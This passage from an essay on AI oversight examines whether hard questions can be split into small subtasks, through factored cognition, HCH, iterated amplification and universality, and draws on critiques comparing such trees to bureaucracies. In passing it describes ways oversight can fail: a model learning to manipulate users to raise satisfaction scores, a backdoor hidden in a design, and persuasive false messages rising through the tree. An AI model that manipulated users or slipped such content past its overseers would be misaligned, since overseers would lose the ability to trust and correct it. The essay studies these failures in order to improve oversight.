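# What bureaucratic division of labor reveals about the limits of task decomposition for oversight

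## Why overseers want to split hard questions into small ones

Task decomposition means dividing a task into subtasks and combining their results. Governments, armies and companies have worked this way for a long time. Some AI safety researchers propose it as a method of oversight, which here means judging and correcting the work of a system that may know more than its overseer. They hope that a person who could never judge a large piece of work as a whole can still judge it in pieces, or can give the pieces to other people and to models she trusts. This only works if thinking itself can be divided, and large organizations have a long record of trying to divide it.

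### The oversight problem

AI agents, models that carry out many-step tasks on their own, now finish work that takes a skilled person a day or more. The usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines it as how long humans take to complete the software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour.

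The exact lengths are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error as large as the variation between human testers would change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same holds for the newer tasks, the 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 hours, which is still longer than a working day, to about 62 hours.

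An overseer who wants to judge such work in full has to read it, understand it and notice what is missing. That might take an afternoon for one agent, and nobody has time to do it for dozens of agents running at once.

Programs can take on some of this load. Software tests can run code and proof checkers can confirm proofs, but many jobs have no such check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. People had to look at the designs to judge them.

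Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe the hardest tasks as "beyond human scale". Their examples include making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person can neither do these jobs nor take in enough of them to judge how well someone else is doing. This is a problem for training, because a model learns from examples or scores, and nobody can supply good ones for such tasks. Trainers could wait for results, but the paper gives ten years as the wait for a public transit system. They could also score the model on something easier to measure, such as reported user satisfaction, but a model that pursues that score hard enough may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Christiano and colleagues propose to build the missing judgment out of smaller judgments that people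 can make.

### One question, a hundred readers

Suppose an AI system has written a hundred-page plan for a new tram line, and a city official has to determine whether the budget covers everything the city is supposed to build. She doesn't have time to read the plan, but she has a hundred readers and can give each of them one page.

1. The official divides her question into two. What does the plan commit the city to building, and what does the budget pay for?
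2. She sends every reader a page with the same two instructions: list any structure that the city is to build, and list any sum of money together with what it pays for. No reader sees a second page, and no reader knows what she wants to find out.
3. The answers come back. Most of them are "none". The reader of page 12 reports two depots, one at the northern end of the line and one at the southern end. The reader of page 71 reports 40 million euros for "the depot".
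4. The official puts the two lists side by side and sees two depots but money for only one. She asks a further question about page 71: which depot is it? The answer is the southern one.
5. She concludes that the budget does not cover the plan, because nobody has set money aside for the northern depot.

Nobody has read the whole plan, and the official has seen only a hundred short answers, but anyone who doubts her conclusion can check it by reading pages 12 and 71. The method also works for longer documents. If the plan ran to ten thousand pages, she could not read all the answers, but she could appoint a hundred coordinators with a hundred readers each and read only the coordinators' reports. This forms a tree, with the official at the top and the readers at the bottom.

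The example goes smoothly because of how the official worded her instructions. "List any sum of money on this page and what it pays for" is a self-contained subtask because a reader can do it without knowing the task it came from. The reader could not do "Mark anything on this page that conflicts with the rest of the plan", because they have not seen the rest of the plan. Christiano and colleagues discuss a similar case, a question about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document. They hope a person can keep breaking the question into parts that depend on less and less of the document, until each part depends only on isolated facts.

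Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many people can do complex thinking together while each sees only a small piece of it. The term also refers to the research program that tests this hypothesis, which Ought, a nonprofit research organization, made its main project in 2018. In a progress report from later that year, Ought described the pieces as "mostly context-free" and wanted them small enough for people who did not know the big picture to supervise. The word "mostly" leaves open how much context a worker may need before the work stops counting as factored. Ought also cautioned that even if thinking can be divided into small pieces, someone still needs a way to train a trustworthy AI system from them.

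Ought's 2018 design is stricter than the tram example. Each worker has a separate workspace containing one question and might have fifteen minutes in total. She can answer the question, write notes, or ask subquestions, which go to other workers. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces. A hundred-page plan won't fit in a short message, so workers can include pointers, which are references that the recipient can open or pass on unopened. The official could use a pointer to send page 71 to a reader without looking at it.

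Isolating workers lets an overseer inspect everything that went into an answer. If the workers share only written messages, nobody can build up unrecorded understanding over the course of the work. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later primer, presents this as a choice between supervising the steps of reasoning and supervising only the final result. So an overseer may want to split a question even when she has time to read the whole answer, so that she can also see how the workers arrived at it.

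Factored generation splits up the work of producing an answer, as the official does when she has her readers find out what the budget covers. Factored evaluation splits up the work of checking an answer someone else produced. In an experiment by Ought (2020), for example, each participant judged a single step of an argument.

### Copies that consult copies

Hiring a hundred human readers for every question would be expensive, and a large tree would need far more. The proposals for AI oversight therefore replace the readers with copies of a single worker. The ideal form of this arrangement is called HCH, a recursive abbreviation of "humans consulting HCH". A person receives a question and can put subquestions to a machine, which answers each one exactly as she would if she had such a machine to consult. In effect she consults copies of herself, who can consult further copies. In the tram example,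 every reader would be a copy of the official who sees one page and has no memory of why she is reading it.

Each copy has to do some work, because a copy who passes her question on unchanged starts a chain that never returns an answer. If she answers easy questions directly and splits hard ones into easier ones, the answers can be passed back up the tree. A tree with ten levels, in which every copy above the lowest level asks ten subquestions, contains 1,111,111,111 copies. Nobody can run HCH, but it serves as a target by describing what one person's judgment might amount to if she had nearly unlimited help from people who think as she does.

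Iterated amplification and distillation is a training method for approaching that target with a manageable amount of work. Christiano and colleagues begin with a person, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. When H receives a question, she can ask copies of X a fixed number of subquestions, one after another, and use their answers to form her own. This step, called amplification, produces a combined system of H and the copies. In the next step, distillation, the researchers train X on the questions and H's final answers so that it learns to give in one step the answer the combined system would have given. The improved X then replaces the old one as H's assistant, and the cycle repeats.

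In the early rounds X is useless, and H can answer only what she could have answered alone. X learns to copy those simple answers. H can then rely on X for simple things and answer slightly harder questions, which X learns next. A model that can list the sums of money on a page can, some rounds later, compare a budget with a building plan. The official can then use her subquestions for something harder, such as whether the passenger forecast justifies building the line. According to Ought's talk, the two steps alternate because amplification alone roughly doubles the tree every round, while distillation puts each round's gains into one fast model, so the working group never needs more than a few members.

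H's time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to predict how she would choose subquestions and combine the answers, and they use it in her place for most of the training. They also point out that the finished model does not keep the tree of subquestions and may reach its answers quite differently from H. An overseer of the finished model therefore cannot trace an answer back through the tree, and Ought held that checking whether the model faithfully reproduces the group's behavior needs its own methods.

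Christiano and colleagues tried the training cycle on five algorithmic puzzles, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64 points. The model being trained, X, learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and it already contained a way of splitting each puzzle. The experiment is good evidence that the training can be stable, but it didn't test whether people can split real questions, as Christiano and colleagues say themselves. Their method relies on the assumption that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy alone.

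### Why the comparison with bureaucracy arises

That assumption is familiar from outside computer science. Christiano and colleagues compare their problem to "organizing a team of humans to outperform individual humans", and they cite the success of many human organizations as support for the assumption.

A government ministry, like HCH, is a tree of workers with partial views who communicate through short messages. When a minister asks whether a housing subsidy is working, a senior official divides the question among departments, the department heads divide it among their staff, and someone who has read three files writes half a page. Each official on the way up condenses what came from below, and the minister reads a single sheet. If ministries lose information because of the shape of the tree, HCH should lose it too, but it may not if the cause is that officials want promotion.

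The comparison is imperfect because the workers in HCH are copies of one person, whereas a ministry employs people with different training, interests and careers. In AI oversight, the person at the top of the tree may also know less than the workers at the bottom, because they may be AI systems more capable than she is.

There are three views on whether cognitive work can be split in the way these proposals require. The first is that almost any question can be split into small pieces, given enough workers and enough tolerance for waste. The second is that organizations have long tried to split such work, and their record shows it cannot be done well enough. The third is that it depends on the task, particularly on whether its parts form groups that affect one another only weakly, which theorists call near-decomposability.

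## The case that almost any question can be split

The view that almost any question can be split comes mainly from Paul Christiano, lead author on the iterated amplification paper. Alex Zhu set it out in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable representation of his views. Zhu's central claim is that "all difficult and creative insights stem from chains of smaller and easier insights". If that is right, a tree of people can answer a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, even though each person thinks for just a few minutes.

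Zhu's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove. Suppose a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove it in 2,000 years. Suppose also that a person with an IQ of 160 needs 100 years to make the progress that the first person makes in one, and that the same ratio holds between 160 and 140 and between 140 and 120. Then a person with an IQ of 120 could prove the theorem in 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The argument works as long as each ratio is finite, because a slower thinker then eventually catches up. Christiano believed that most humans above some threshold of intelligence would eventually catch up, but that chimpanzees never would.

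The argument so far is that more time can make up for less ability. HCH also needs many copies of a person to make up for less time, which is harder because someone who reflects for two billion years can build on what she has already understood, while nobody in HCH thinks for long. The case that copies can replace time rests on four premises.

1. Any train of thought consists of short steps.
2. Each step needs only a limited amount of context.
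3. Whoever takes a step can get that context in writing, either in the question itself or by asking for it.
4. The tree may be very wasteful, because a trained model later imitates its output cheaply.

One of the puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used fits all four. There are 64 numbered rooms, each with a sign pointing to another room, and the task is to find where you end up if you start in room 5 and follow 40 signs. A worker can ask one copy where 20 signs lead from room 5, hear "room 17", and ask another copy where 20 signs lead from room 17. Those copies split their questions in the same way until someone only has to look at a single sign. Each worker needs to know only a room and a number of signs, not why anyone is asking.

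Real questions are messier, but on the hopeful view they can be split the same way. To compare two designs for a public transit system, Christiano and colleagues would ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks. To answer the question about cost, they would ask about construction, then find similar projects and work out how this one differs. A person still has to combine the answers, which takes value judgments, such as which risks a city should accept. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these judgments from how that person combines the answers.

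A worker who doesn't know how to split a question can delegate that decision. Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought suggested in 2018 that the worker first ask what approach to take, then pass the reply to someone else as an instruction. The question about the approach can itself be split into a large tree of sub-questions.

### Why the tree might do better than a bureaucracy

Critics such as John Wentworth cite the record of human organizations as evidence against the claim that almost any question can be split. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2022 with four reasons why a tree of models differs from a real bureaucracy.

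Shah's first reason is that the people in a typical bureaucracy don't share its goals. A department head may slant a report to protect her budget, so her superiors have to spend time checking it. A model trained only to answer the question it is given has no such motive. If this is true, a coordinator can at least treat every report as an honest attempt to help, and the tree avoids whatever organizations lose to conflicting interests, though how much they lose is disputed.

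Honest workers with no selfish motives can still get things wrong together. In an example from Zhu, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes increasing the number of views, and a second group pursues that subgoal competently without understanding what it is for, for instance by counting every view three times.

Shah also pointed out that the workers are copies of one model, so its designers need to work out a protocol only once. A ministry that wants its staff to write reports in a certain way must teach every one of them. In the tram example, the official might want readers to say which depot a sum of money is for whenever a page mentions one. She would have to train a hundred human readers, but with copies she could spend the same effort on testing better instructions. This seems to me the most solid of the four reasons, and Wentworth accepted it. It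 only helps if a good protocol exists, though, since every copy will follow a bad one too.

Another difference is size. After 100 rounds of amplification and distillation in which each worker can ask two subquestions, the model approximates a group of 2^100 workers, or more than 10^20 for every person alive. A group that large could use methods that no ministry would consider, such as checking every sentence in a large library against every other for contradictions. Shah expected the approximation to be fairly bad, and conceded that size is an advantage for the tree only if larger groups do at least slightly better than smaller ones. If they do worse, a group of 2^100 would do disastrously. The argument from size therefore depends on the other three differences and on Shah's impression that small human teams beat individuals.

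The last reason is that the public and the authorities watch large organizations and force rules on them that a small team can ignore. Presumably nobody would do this to a tree of models, so if these rules cause much of what is wrong with bureaucracies, the tree would avoid those problems. But overseers also require workers to write down their reasoning so that someone can inspect it. Shah was unsure whether this might cause the same kind of trouble. I think the worry is serious, because an overseer can't drop the requirement without giving up one of her main reasons for splitting the work.

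### Do the premises hold?

The premise about short steps is certainly true in one sense. Stuhlmüller observed that a tree of workers with pointers can carry out any algorithm, because each worker can execute one instruction. But somebody has to write the algorithm first, and a thousand clerks can run a chess program without knowing how to play chess. Stuhlmüller likewise said that if the tree fails at a problem, it is because it can't come up with the right program by composing short tasks.

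This matters for safety as well as for ability. Zhu lists as an open problem whether people can split every task they care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". If the workers are only transistors, their good sense is no longer a safeguard, because each could approve of her own step while the whole computation did something they would all object to.

People also do some tasks well without being able to say how. Zhu thinks Go is easy to split, because the workers can search through possible moves and replies. To recognize a picture, they can ask about features that people have words for. Translation is harder. According to Zhu, Christiano conceded that workers may at some point have to rely on a statistical regularity, that X commonly leads to Y, which they can't break down further. That step may be short for someone who has absorbed both languages, but a worker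 who hasn't can't replace it with easier steps.

The premise about limited context is harder to defend when solving a problem depends on earlier learning. Stuhlmüller gave the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved many simpler problems and picked up concepts and rules of thumb on the way. A worker who is new to the problem and has fifteen minutes lacks this background, so other workers must write it down in a form she can use almost immediately. Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how to do that.

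Zhu asks how people who don't know calculus could design a rocket, and thinks this would be difficult for HCH with isolated workers. The proposed answer is strong HCH, a variant in which workers can also talk to one another directly and read and write to a shared memory. Knowledge builds up in the memory, which the workers maintain rather like ants in a colony. Zhu admitted to still being somewhat confused about the details.

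Strong HCH makes it more plausible that almost any question can be split, but it can also make the answers harder to check. Once workers share a memory, an answer may depend on a library that thousands of them wrote and nobody has read in full. Everything is still in writing, but the overseer may need another tree of workers to check it.

Writing down the context is a separate difficulty. Christiano (2019), in *Towards formalizing universality*, noted that people have some knowledge and know-how they can use only when they see a large input. An editor who reads a whole novel may notice that a character has stopped sounding like himself. She could not notice this from single pages, and she might not be able to list in advance what readers of single pages should look for.

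Christiano wanted to limit what each worker sees because he expected arbitrarily complex inputs to lead people to behave badly. The range of allowed inputs has to be narrow enough that workers stay reasonable and still rich enough for the tree to reason about anything. He hoped that such a range exists but did not show that it does. He also thought a team might misbehave on unusual inputs even if every member saw only ordinary ones.

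Stuhlmüller compared the difficulty of making thought explicit with the history of "good old-fashioned AI", the attempt to build intelligence out of explicit symbols and rules. He said that Ought was essentially trying to succeed where that program had failed. Ought's main advantage was that it could allow exponentially large computations, since it never planned to run them directly. The case therefore depends heavily on the fourth premise, that waste doesn't matter.

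The puzzles offer some support for it. Depending on the puzzle, Christiano and colleagues needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program that split the questions, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Following the splits directly would have been inefficient for all five puzzles, but the trained model may learn a faster method. They expected real tasks to need many more examples of splitting.

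They also wrote that the group doesn't have to be efficient and "just needs to help *at all*". If ten agents together do 10% better than one, the model has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so the method can work on tasks that a human team could not speed up by working in parallel.

The low bar is less reassuring once the cycle repeats, because the model loses some quality each time it imitates the group. Suppose we could measure quality on a single scale, and that the group improves on one copy by 10% while imitation loses 5% of the result. Each round then multiplies quality by 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and 100 rounds multiply it by about 80. If imitation loses 10%, each round multiplies quality by 0.99, and after 100 rounds the model has about 37% of its original quality. Real gains are unlikely to stay constant for 100 rounds, but this toy calculation shows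 that a few percentage points of imitation loss can determine whether the model improves or gets worse.

Mistakes also accumulate inside the tree. In the puzzles, the group was slightly less accurate on questions that needed one more level of splitting, because it had to get several correct answers from the level below. Zhu mentions a remedy that Christiano calls reliability amplification, which combines several unreliable answers into a more reliable one. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90% of the time. But the workers are copies. That makes it easy to give them a common protocol, but it also makes them likely to share blind spots, and voting doesn't correct a mistake they all make.

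### What a tree could do and what an overseer can afford

Much of the optimistic case for decomposition supports the claim that a large enough tree of subquestions could answer almost any question. An overseer needs a tree she can answer well with the time and people she has, which is a much harder requirement to meet.

In a thought experiment from Ought, each worker has fifteen minutes and can consult 100 copies of themselves. One level of copies adds up to about 25 hours of work. A second level makes it about 2,500 hours, which is more than a working year, and a third makes it about 250,000 hours, or 125 working years. No real organization could answer a question that takes ten levels.

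Iterated amplification is supposed to close this gap with small groups, but this requires every group to outperform a single copy and the model to keep most of the improvement. Neither condition follows from the fact that an unlimited tree could in principle prove Fermat's Last Theorem. Conversely, a small tree that improves an overseer's judgment of budgets and building plans is useful even if no tree of any size can translate a poem.

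Christiano's standard for the overseer's judgment is universality, which roughly means that she knows everything that the system she is judging knows. Suppose that an AI system designs a computer with a backdoor that would let an attacker take control. If the backdoor would work, a universal overseer knows about it. She can still be wrong about some things, as long as the system has no expected advantage over her.

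The definition compares two sets of beliefs. Call the overseer A and the system C. We learn what A believes by asking. C may not answer honestly, or may not answer questions at all, so we consider every reasonable way of working out its beliefs from what it does. Write E for our own expectations and E_A for A's. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable piece of information Φ about what A and C believe,

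E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

An overseer A dominates a system C if, whatever we learn about what A and C believe, our best estimate of a quantity X is the estimate we expect A to give. If A puts the cost of a depot at 40 million euros and C puts it at 60 million, our best estimate is 40 million. A method of oversight is universal if it supplies such an overseer for every system C.

Christiano was mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the system they judge. He hoped, for example, that a version of HCH with some constant multiple of a given budget would dominate one with that budget. By this standard, a tree of 2^100 workers that can find the backdoor in the design of a system that uses little compute is no help if no smaller tree can find it. Universality in this sense is much closer to what oversight needs than the claim that some tree, however large, could work out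 the answer.

The standard is also demanding. Christiano worried most about computations that "just work". A training process may search a huge number of programs and keep one that predicts well, although nobody can explain why it does. The overseer can't ignore what that program has learned, because its record is a good reason to trust it. She has to learn from the record that the program works, then find out what its internal quantities represent in the world. Christiano thought a sufficiently careful reasoner could probably do this, but he called his discussion speculative.

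He was more doubtful about the versions that someone could build. He considered HCH with tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. He also considered debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, with the debaters trained alongside the system in question. He thought that none of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without additional mechanisms, even if the idealized versions turned out to be universal.

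## The case that organizations show it cannot be done

Some people who have worked in companies doubt that cognitive work divides well. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher who had worked at several startups, argued this in a 2022 post that he called a one-sided rant. He argued that companies have a strong incentive to find a reliable way to split hard thinking into small pieces, because it could make them a great deal of money. In his experience, they still split such work badly. He saw no reason to expect better from a tree of people with a few minutes each, or from models that imitate people. He was not surprised by the poor results of an experiment in which Ought had people solve programming puzzles in short relays.

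### What coordination costs

Wentworth's earlier post *Coordination as a Scarce Resource* describes a car dealership whose marketing department advertises particular cars without the salespeople knowing which ones, so customers' calls about those cars cause confusion. This happens because the two departments don't sit together or talk much, not because anyone is hoarding information. Even if marketing handed over its list, someone would have to turn it into a form the salespeople could use.

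Wentworth takes high pay as a sign of how hard such problems are. Entrepreneurs, managers, investment bankers and property developers coordinate other people for a living, and tend to earn more when the coordination is more complicated. But pay is weak evidence, because managers also help decide who earns what. In *Why Large Bureaucratic Organizations?* (2024), Wentworth himself later suggested that managers hire largely because having more people beneath them raises their status, and that they keep hiring until the budget runs out. He wasn't very confident in this model, but if it is right, large companies were never trying very hard to split work well, so their failures are poor evidence that it can't be done.

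His better evidence comes from startups of about twenty people, where colleagues mostly shared a goal but still had plenty of coordination problems. Wei Dai, in a reply to the post, put more of the blame on conflicting interests.

Wentworth's own explanation is that good interfaces are scarce. An interface is what someone working on one part of a divided task needs to know about another part to make the two fit together. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he recalls a designer and an engineer who spent half an hour failing to agree on a small change to a web page. The designer wanted one element at the top and everything else left where it was. The engineer kept answering that anything placed at the top pushes the rest down. The designer's software built pages from the bottom up, while the engineer's built them from the top down. One sentence about the software would have ended the argument,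 but neither knew the other needed to hear it.

Wentworth claims that people struggle to find a good way of splitting a problem when nobody has found one before. Buying gasoline is easy by comparison, because the buyer names a quantity, a grade, a place and a time, and existing standards cover the rest. Wentworth grants that production lines and competitive markets split work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world.

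Much of this is a complaint about efficiency. The dealership could pay someone to carry the list across the building every morning, and perhaps it doesn't because the mix-ups cost less than the salary. An oversight tree doesn't have to be efficient in this way. One defender of HCH suggested that it could devote more than 99% of its effort to making its answers robust, with many teams trying different approaches and criticizing one another. Wentworth responded to this kind of argument that if extra coordinators kept being useful, he would expect companies to spend the largest share of their budgets on them, and most don't.

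But a company stops hiring coordinators when the next one would bring in less than her salary, even though she might still bring in something. In the thought experiment, workers are nearly free, so a tree could keep adding them long after that point. In practice they are not, and Christiano thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly doom a method for aligning AI, so training has to remove most of the waste.

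### The business owner and the lawyer

Adding workers doesn't help when nobody in the group knows what to ask. Wentworth's example is a business owner who draws up a contract with a lawyer. The owner has a rough idea of what she wants but doesn't know the law, and the lawyer knows the law but not what she wants. Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contract law would write alone.

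For example, suppose the owner runs a bakery and is about to supply a chain of cafés. The lawyer asks about prices, quantities and delivery times, and she answers every question truthfully. He then accepts a common clause under which the cafés pay no more than the lowest price the bakery charges any other customer. The owner has been planning to sell bread to a school at half price. She never mentioned this plan because she didn't know it was relevant to the café contract, and the lawyer had no reason to suspect it existed. An owner who knew contract law would have seen the conflict as soon as she read the clause.

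A more careful lawyer would have asked about other customers, and a second lawyer could look for whatever the first one forgot. This extra work catches the gaps that contracts usually have, but it is less likely to catch a gap that comes from something specific to this bakery. To catch that kind of gap, the lawyer has to learn the business or the owner has to learn some law, and then they no longer divide the knowledge between them.

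Wentworth chose the example because it resembles sandwiching, a type of experiment proposed by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. As he described it, a person who lacks the expertise to solve their problem works with a model that has that expertise, and the aim is for the two to do at least as well as a human expert. Cotra considered the outcome open. Wentworth thought that centuries of experience with lawyers and clients had already settled the question, but he supported this with similar cases from his own work rather than measurements. In one, a product designer who could program did far better than a designer paired with an engineer.

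Most business owners are presumably still better off with a lawyer than without one. An overseer of a very capable AI system also can't hire someone who knows both sides, because no such person exists. She needs to know whether she can trust what the pair produces. The example is most troubling for oversight here because, as *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* points out, people who hire an expert often can't tell good work from sloppy work.

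Wentworth argued against the defender of HCH that if you can't distinguish real expertise from a prestigious imitation, you probably can't tell which advisers could either, so consulting more advisers leaves you with the same problem. He said this limits both what the tree can do and how efficiently it does it. A misunderstanding at the top is just as hard to repair. If the official's question doesn't express what she wants to know, a billion workers can answer it perfectly, but none of them can check the question against what she meant.

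The defender replied that workers can ask about ambiguities at every step, and that a team of hand-picked experts could replace the single person. The tree could also send the original question unaltered to many groups, so the answer wouldn't depend on one way of splitting it. Wentworth answered that nobody watching a tree can tell that it is overlooking a question unless they already know the question. He admitted that the same is true of a person thinking alone. But he argued that nobody can do better than their own reasoning, whereas a tree that reasons differently might overlook more.

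### When one part won't split

Production lines show that some tasks can be split, but a general method of oversight has to split nearly every task it is used on, and then the parts of those tasks. Wentworth argued that failing to split just one part without missing something crucial may ruin the result. As a toy example, suppose a task has 100 essential parts and people split each one correctly 99% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and nobody catches any, they will split all 100 correctly only about 37% of the time. With 1,000 parts, the figure falls to 0.004%.

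Workers will catch some of the questions that can't be split. A worker who notices one can say so, and her coordinator can give the whole question to someone with more time. That takes more effort but doesn't make the answer wrong.

A failure that nobody notices is worse. Suppose that, under page 40 of the tram plan, the tram manufacturer must build the northern depot at its own expense. The page contains no sum of money and nothing the city itself has to build, so its reader correctly answers "none". The official then concludes that nobody is paying for the northern depot. Anyone who checks her conclusion against pages 12 and 71 will find that both readers reported accurately. The mistake is in the two questions she started with, and adding more readers with the same instructions would only repeat it.

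The defender of HCH saw no strong reason to expect a careful tree to give a wrong answer instead of admitting its limits. That is plausible when a worker finds her question confusing, but the reader of page 40 had no reason to be confused.

### Messages that travel well

Workers with good intentions may also send the wrong things up the tree. Wentworth relies on *Unconscious Economics*, a blog post about how incentives work when nobody is consciously following them. If a video site pays creators by the view, those who naturally write slightly more sensational titles will attract more viewers and gain influence. The site fills up with sensational titles even if no creator changes how she writes.

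Wentworth expects a similar selection among messages. A worker far down the tree might ignore her question, reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and attach an argument. If the argument is gripping, each coordinator above her would pass it on. Other messages would compete with it, and the ones people most readily repeat would reach the top, whether or not they are true.

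The ten-level tree of copies has a billion workers at its lowest level. If one in a million of them sends such a message, there are 1,000 messages, and each has to get past eight coordinators to reach the person at the top. If every coordinator has an even chance of passing it on, a message gets through about 0.4% of the time. If it is so compelling that each coordinator passes it on nine times out of ten, it gets through about 43% of the time, roughly a hundred times as often, because the advantage compounds at each level.

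The same arithmetic favors true claims if coordinators pass them on more readily than false ones. That depends on how well they can check what they receive, and checking is hard with fifteen minutes and little context. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic about a tree whose workers could run experiments. Narrow questions should also help. A reader who must list sums of money has little room to include an urgent appeal in the answer, and a coordinator can immediately discard one.

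This objection is about correctness, and it gets stronger as the tree grows, because more workers produce more messages for selection to act on. Wentworth adds that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers without meaning to, and an answer with no visible counterevidence is more likely to be passed on. But he supports the argument with analogies, and nobody in the discussion had measured the effect in a tree. Shah, who defended the hopeful view, agreed that selection could become a major problem, but he knew of no good real-world evidence that it was enough by itself to make teams of agents useless.

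### Ten engineers or a hundred

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, based his objection on his experience on engineering teams. He wrote that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any one of them could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to each other until they all understand much of the same material. A hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time, he argued, can't replace them.

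At his last job, Byrnes often sketched algorithms, read the specifications of lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He wasn't the best person for any of these tasks. He did them because the best solution to a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm, and a chip problem sometimes disappeared once someone realized that the users needed something else. A specialist who knew only about the laser would have kept trying to improve it.

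Suppose it takes 30 hours to understand a project. Ten engineers with 100 hours each spend 300 hours on this and have 700 left for the design. A hundred engineers with ten hours each have the same total, but none of them gets more than a third of the way to understanding the project. A thousand engineers with ten hours each would do no better. If a task needs one person to have this kind of understanding, the tree's tolerance for waste doesn't help, because adding workers doesn't give any of them more time.

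Byrnes made a related point about memory. In a meeting, someone may say nothing for an hour and then speak up because a colleague proposes an idea she tried last week. In factored cognition, he wrote, you present your report and leave the room. A coordinator can call you back with another question, but only if she suspects you know something relevant.

Defenders of task decomposition can point out that groups often beat individuals. One of Wentworth's readers noted that nearly all Y Combinator startups that sold or went public for more than $100 million had over 100 employees. Wentworth replied that success often leads to hiring, rather than the reverse, and that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. A hundred people also work a hundred times as many hours as one person. A group's success supports factored cognition only if each member does just a small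 piece of the work.

Another reader guessed, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with the square root of its size. Ten people would then work about three times as fast as one, far more than the 10% improvement that Christiano and colleagues thought would be enough to learn from. Even Wentworth expected a small team of copies of himself to do much better than he would alone. But people on real teams can talk to each other and remember earlier work, so their success is better evidence for small groups with shared context than for isolated workers who each have fifteen minutes.

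Large engineering projects do get split up. In *How to partition teams to move fast?*, an online debate, one participant recalls that early SpaceX divided its work into structures, avionics, propulsion and launch. Another accepts that teams can work through narrow interfaces, but expects them to lose a lot of efficiency in exchange for working in parallel. But these pieces are very large, and an engineer responsible for propulsion presumably has months to learn how it affects everything else.

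The researchers Miton and Jackson argue that many technologies would never have evolved without ways of distributing cognition, such as controls that let people drive without understanding the engine, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. Miton acknowledges that such interfaces widen the gap between using a technology and understanding it. That gap matters less for a driver than for an overseer, who has to judge whether the system is doing what it should.

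### Who understands the whole

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, had raised the problem of understanding in a 2018 critique of Christiano's proposal. Christiano had described to him a large group of people who each live for one day and pass messages along without anyone seeing the whole picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who speaks only English but follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The room as a whole produces good Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand a word of it and, as Yudkowsky pointed out, can't use the room to order the food he likes.

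He meant this as a warning that good people can run a harmful system without knowing it, as in Zhu's worry about "human transistors". He also tried to show that the problem is hard to avoid. He imagined workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening, and asked how a group of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks that relies on calculus. He chose this method because he knew of no everyday metaphor that would explain it well enough to someone who doesn't know calculus.

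The workers could leave notes for their successors, but each successor would have only a day to read them. Yudkowsky thought the group might succeed if the workers blindly carried out the steps of some larger intelligent program. But then none of them could tell whether the program was using its new method for good or harm. Even if they were free to break the rules whenever they disapproved, they wouldn't know when to disapprove. Adding workers would not make the group safer, even if it made the group more capable.

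Christiano agreed that good parts don't guarantee a good whole. He argued that a system goes wrong because something in it is optimizing for the wrong thing. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He conceded that if the workers did start a harmful optimization process, "we're back to square one". His approach doesn't require any worker to understand the whole, but someone still has to recognize harmful optimization spread over thousands of workspaces. Christiano didn't claim to have a finished method for that.

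The two were closer on what people could do with more time. Yudkowsky thought a civilization of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things, though it might still go wrong in other ways. Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes, but he thought even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers. Yudkowsky doubted a system of people with an IQ of 90 who live for one day would ever invent the wheel. Christiano thought the underlying disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he proposed settling it with experiments on simple tasks where their intuitions differed.

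## The case that it depends on how the parts of a task interact

The third view, that it depends on the task, goes back to Herbert Simon, who studied organizations and human problem solving. Simon (1962) argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* that complex systems often consist of groups of parts that interact strongly within each group and weakly between groups. He called such systems nearly decomposable. His examples range from molecules to companies, where two people in the same department usually deal with each other more than two people in different departments do.

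### Rooms and cubicles

Simon explains the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms are good but not perfect insulators. Thin partitions divide each room into cubicles and let heat through easily.

Suppose a building has two rooms, A and B, with two cubicles in each. The table gives made-up rates at which one cubicle warms another, in degrees per hour for each degree of temperature difference between them.

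| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
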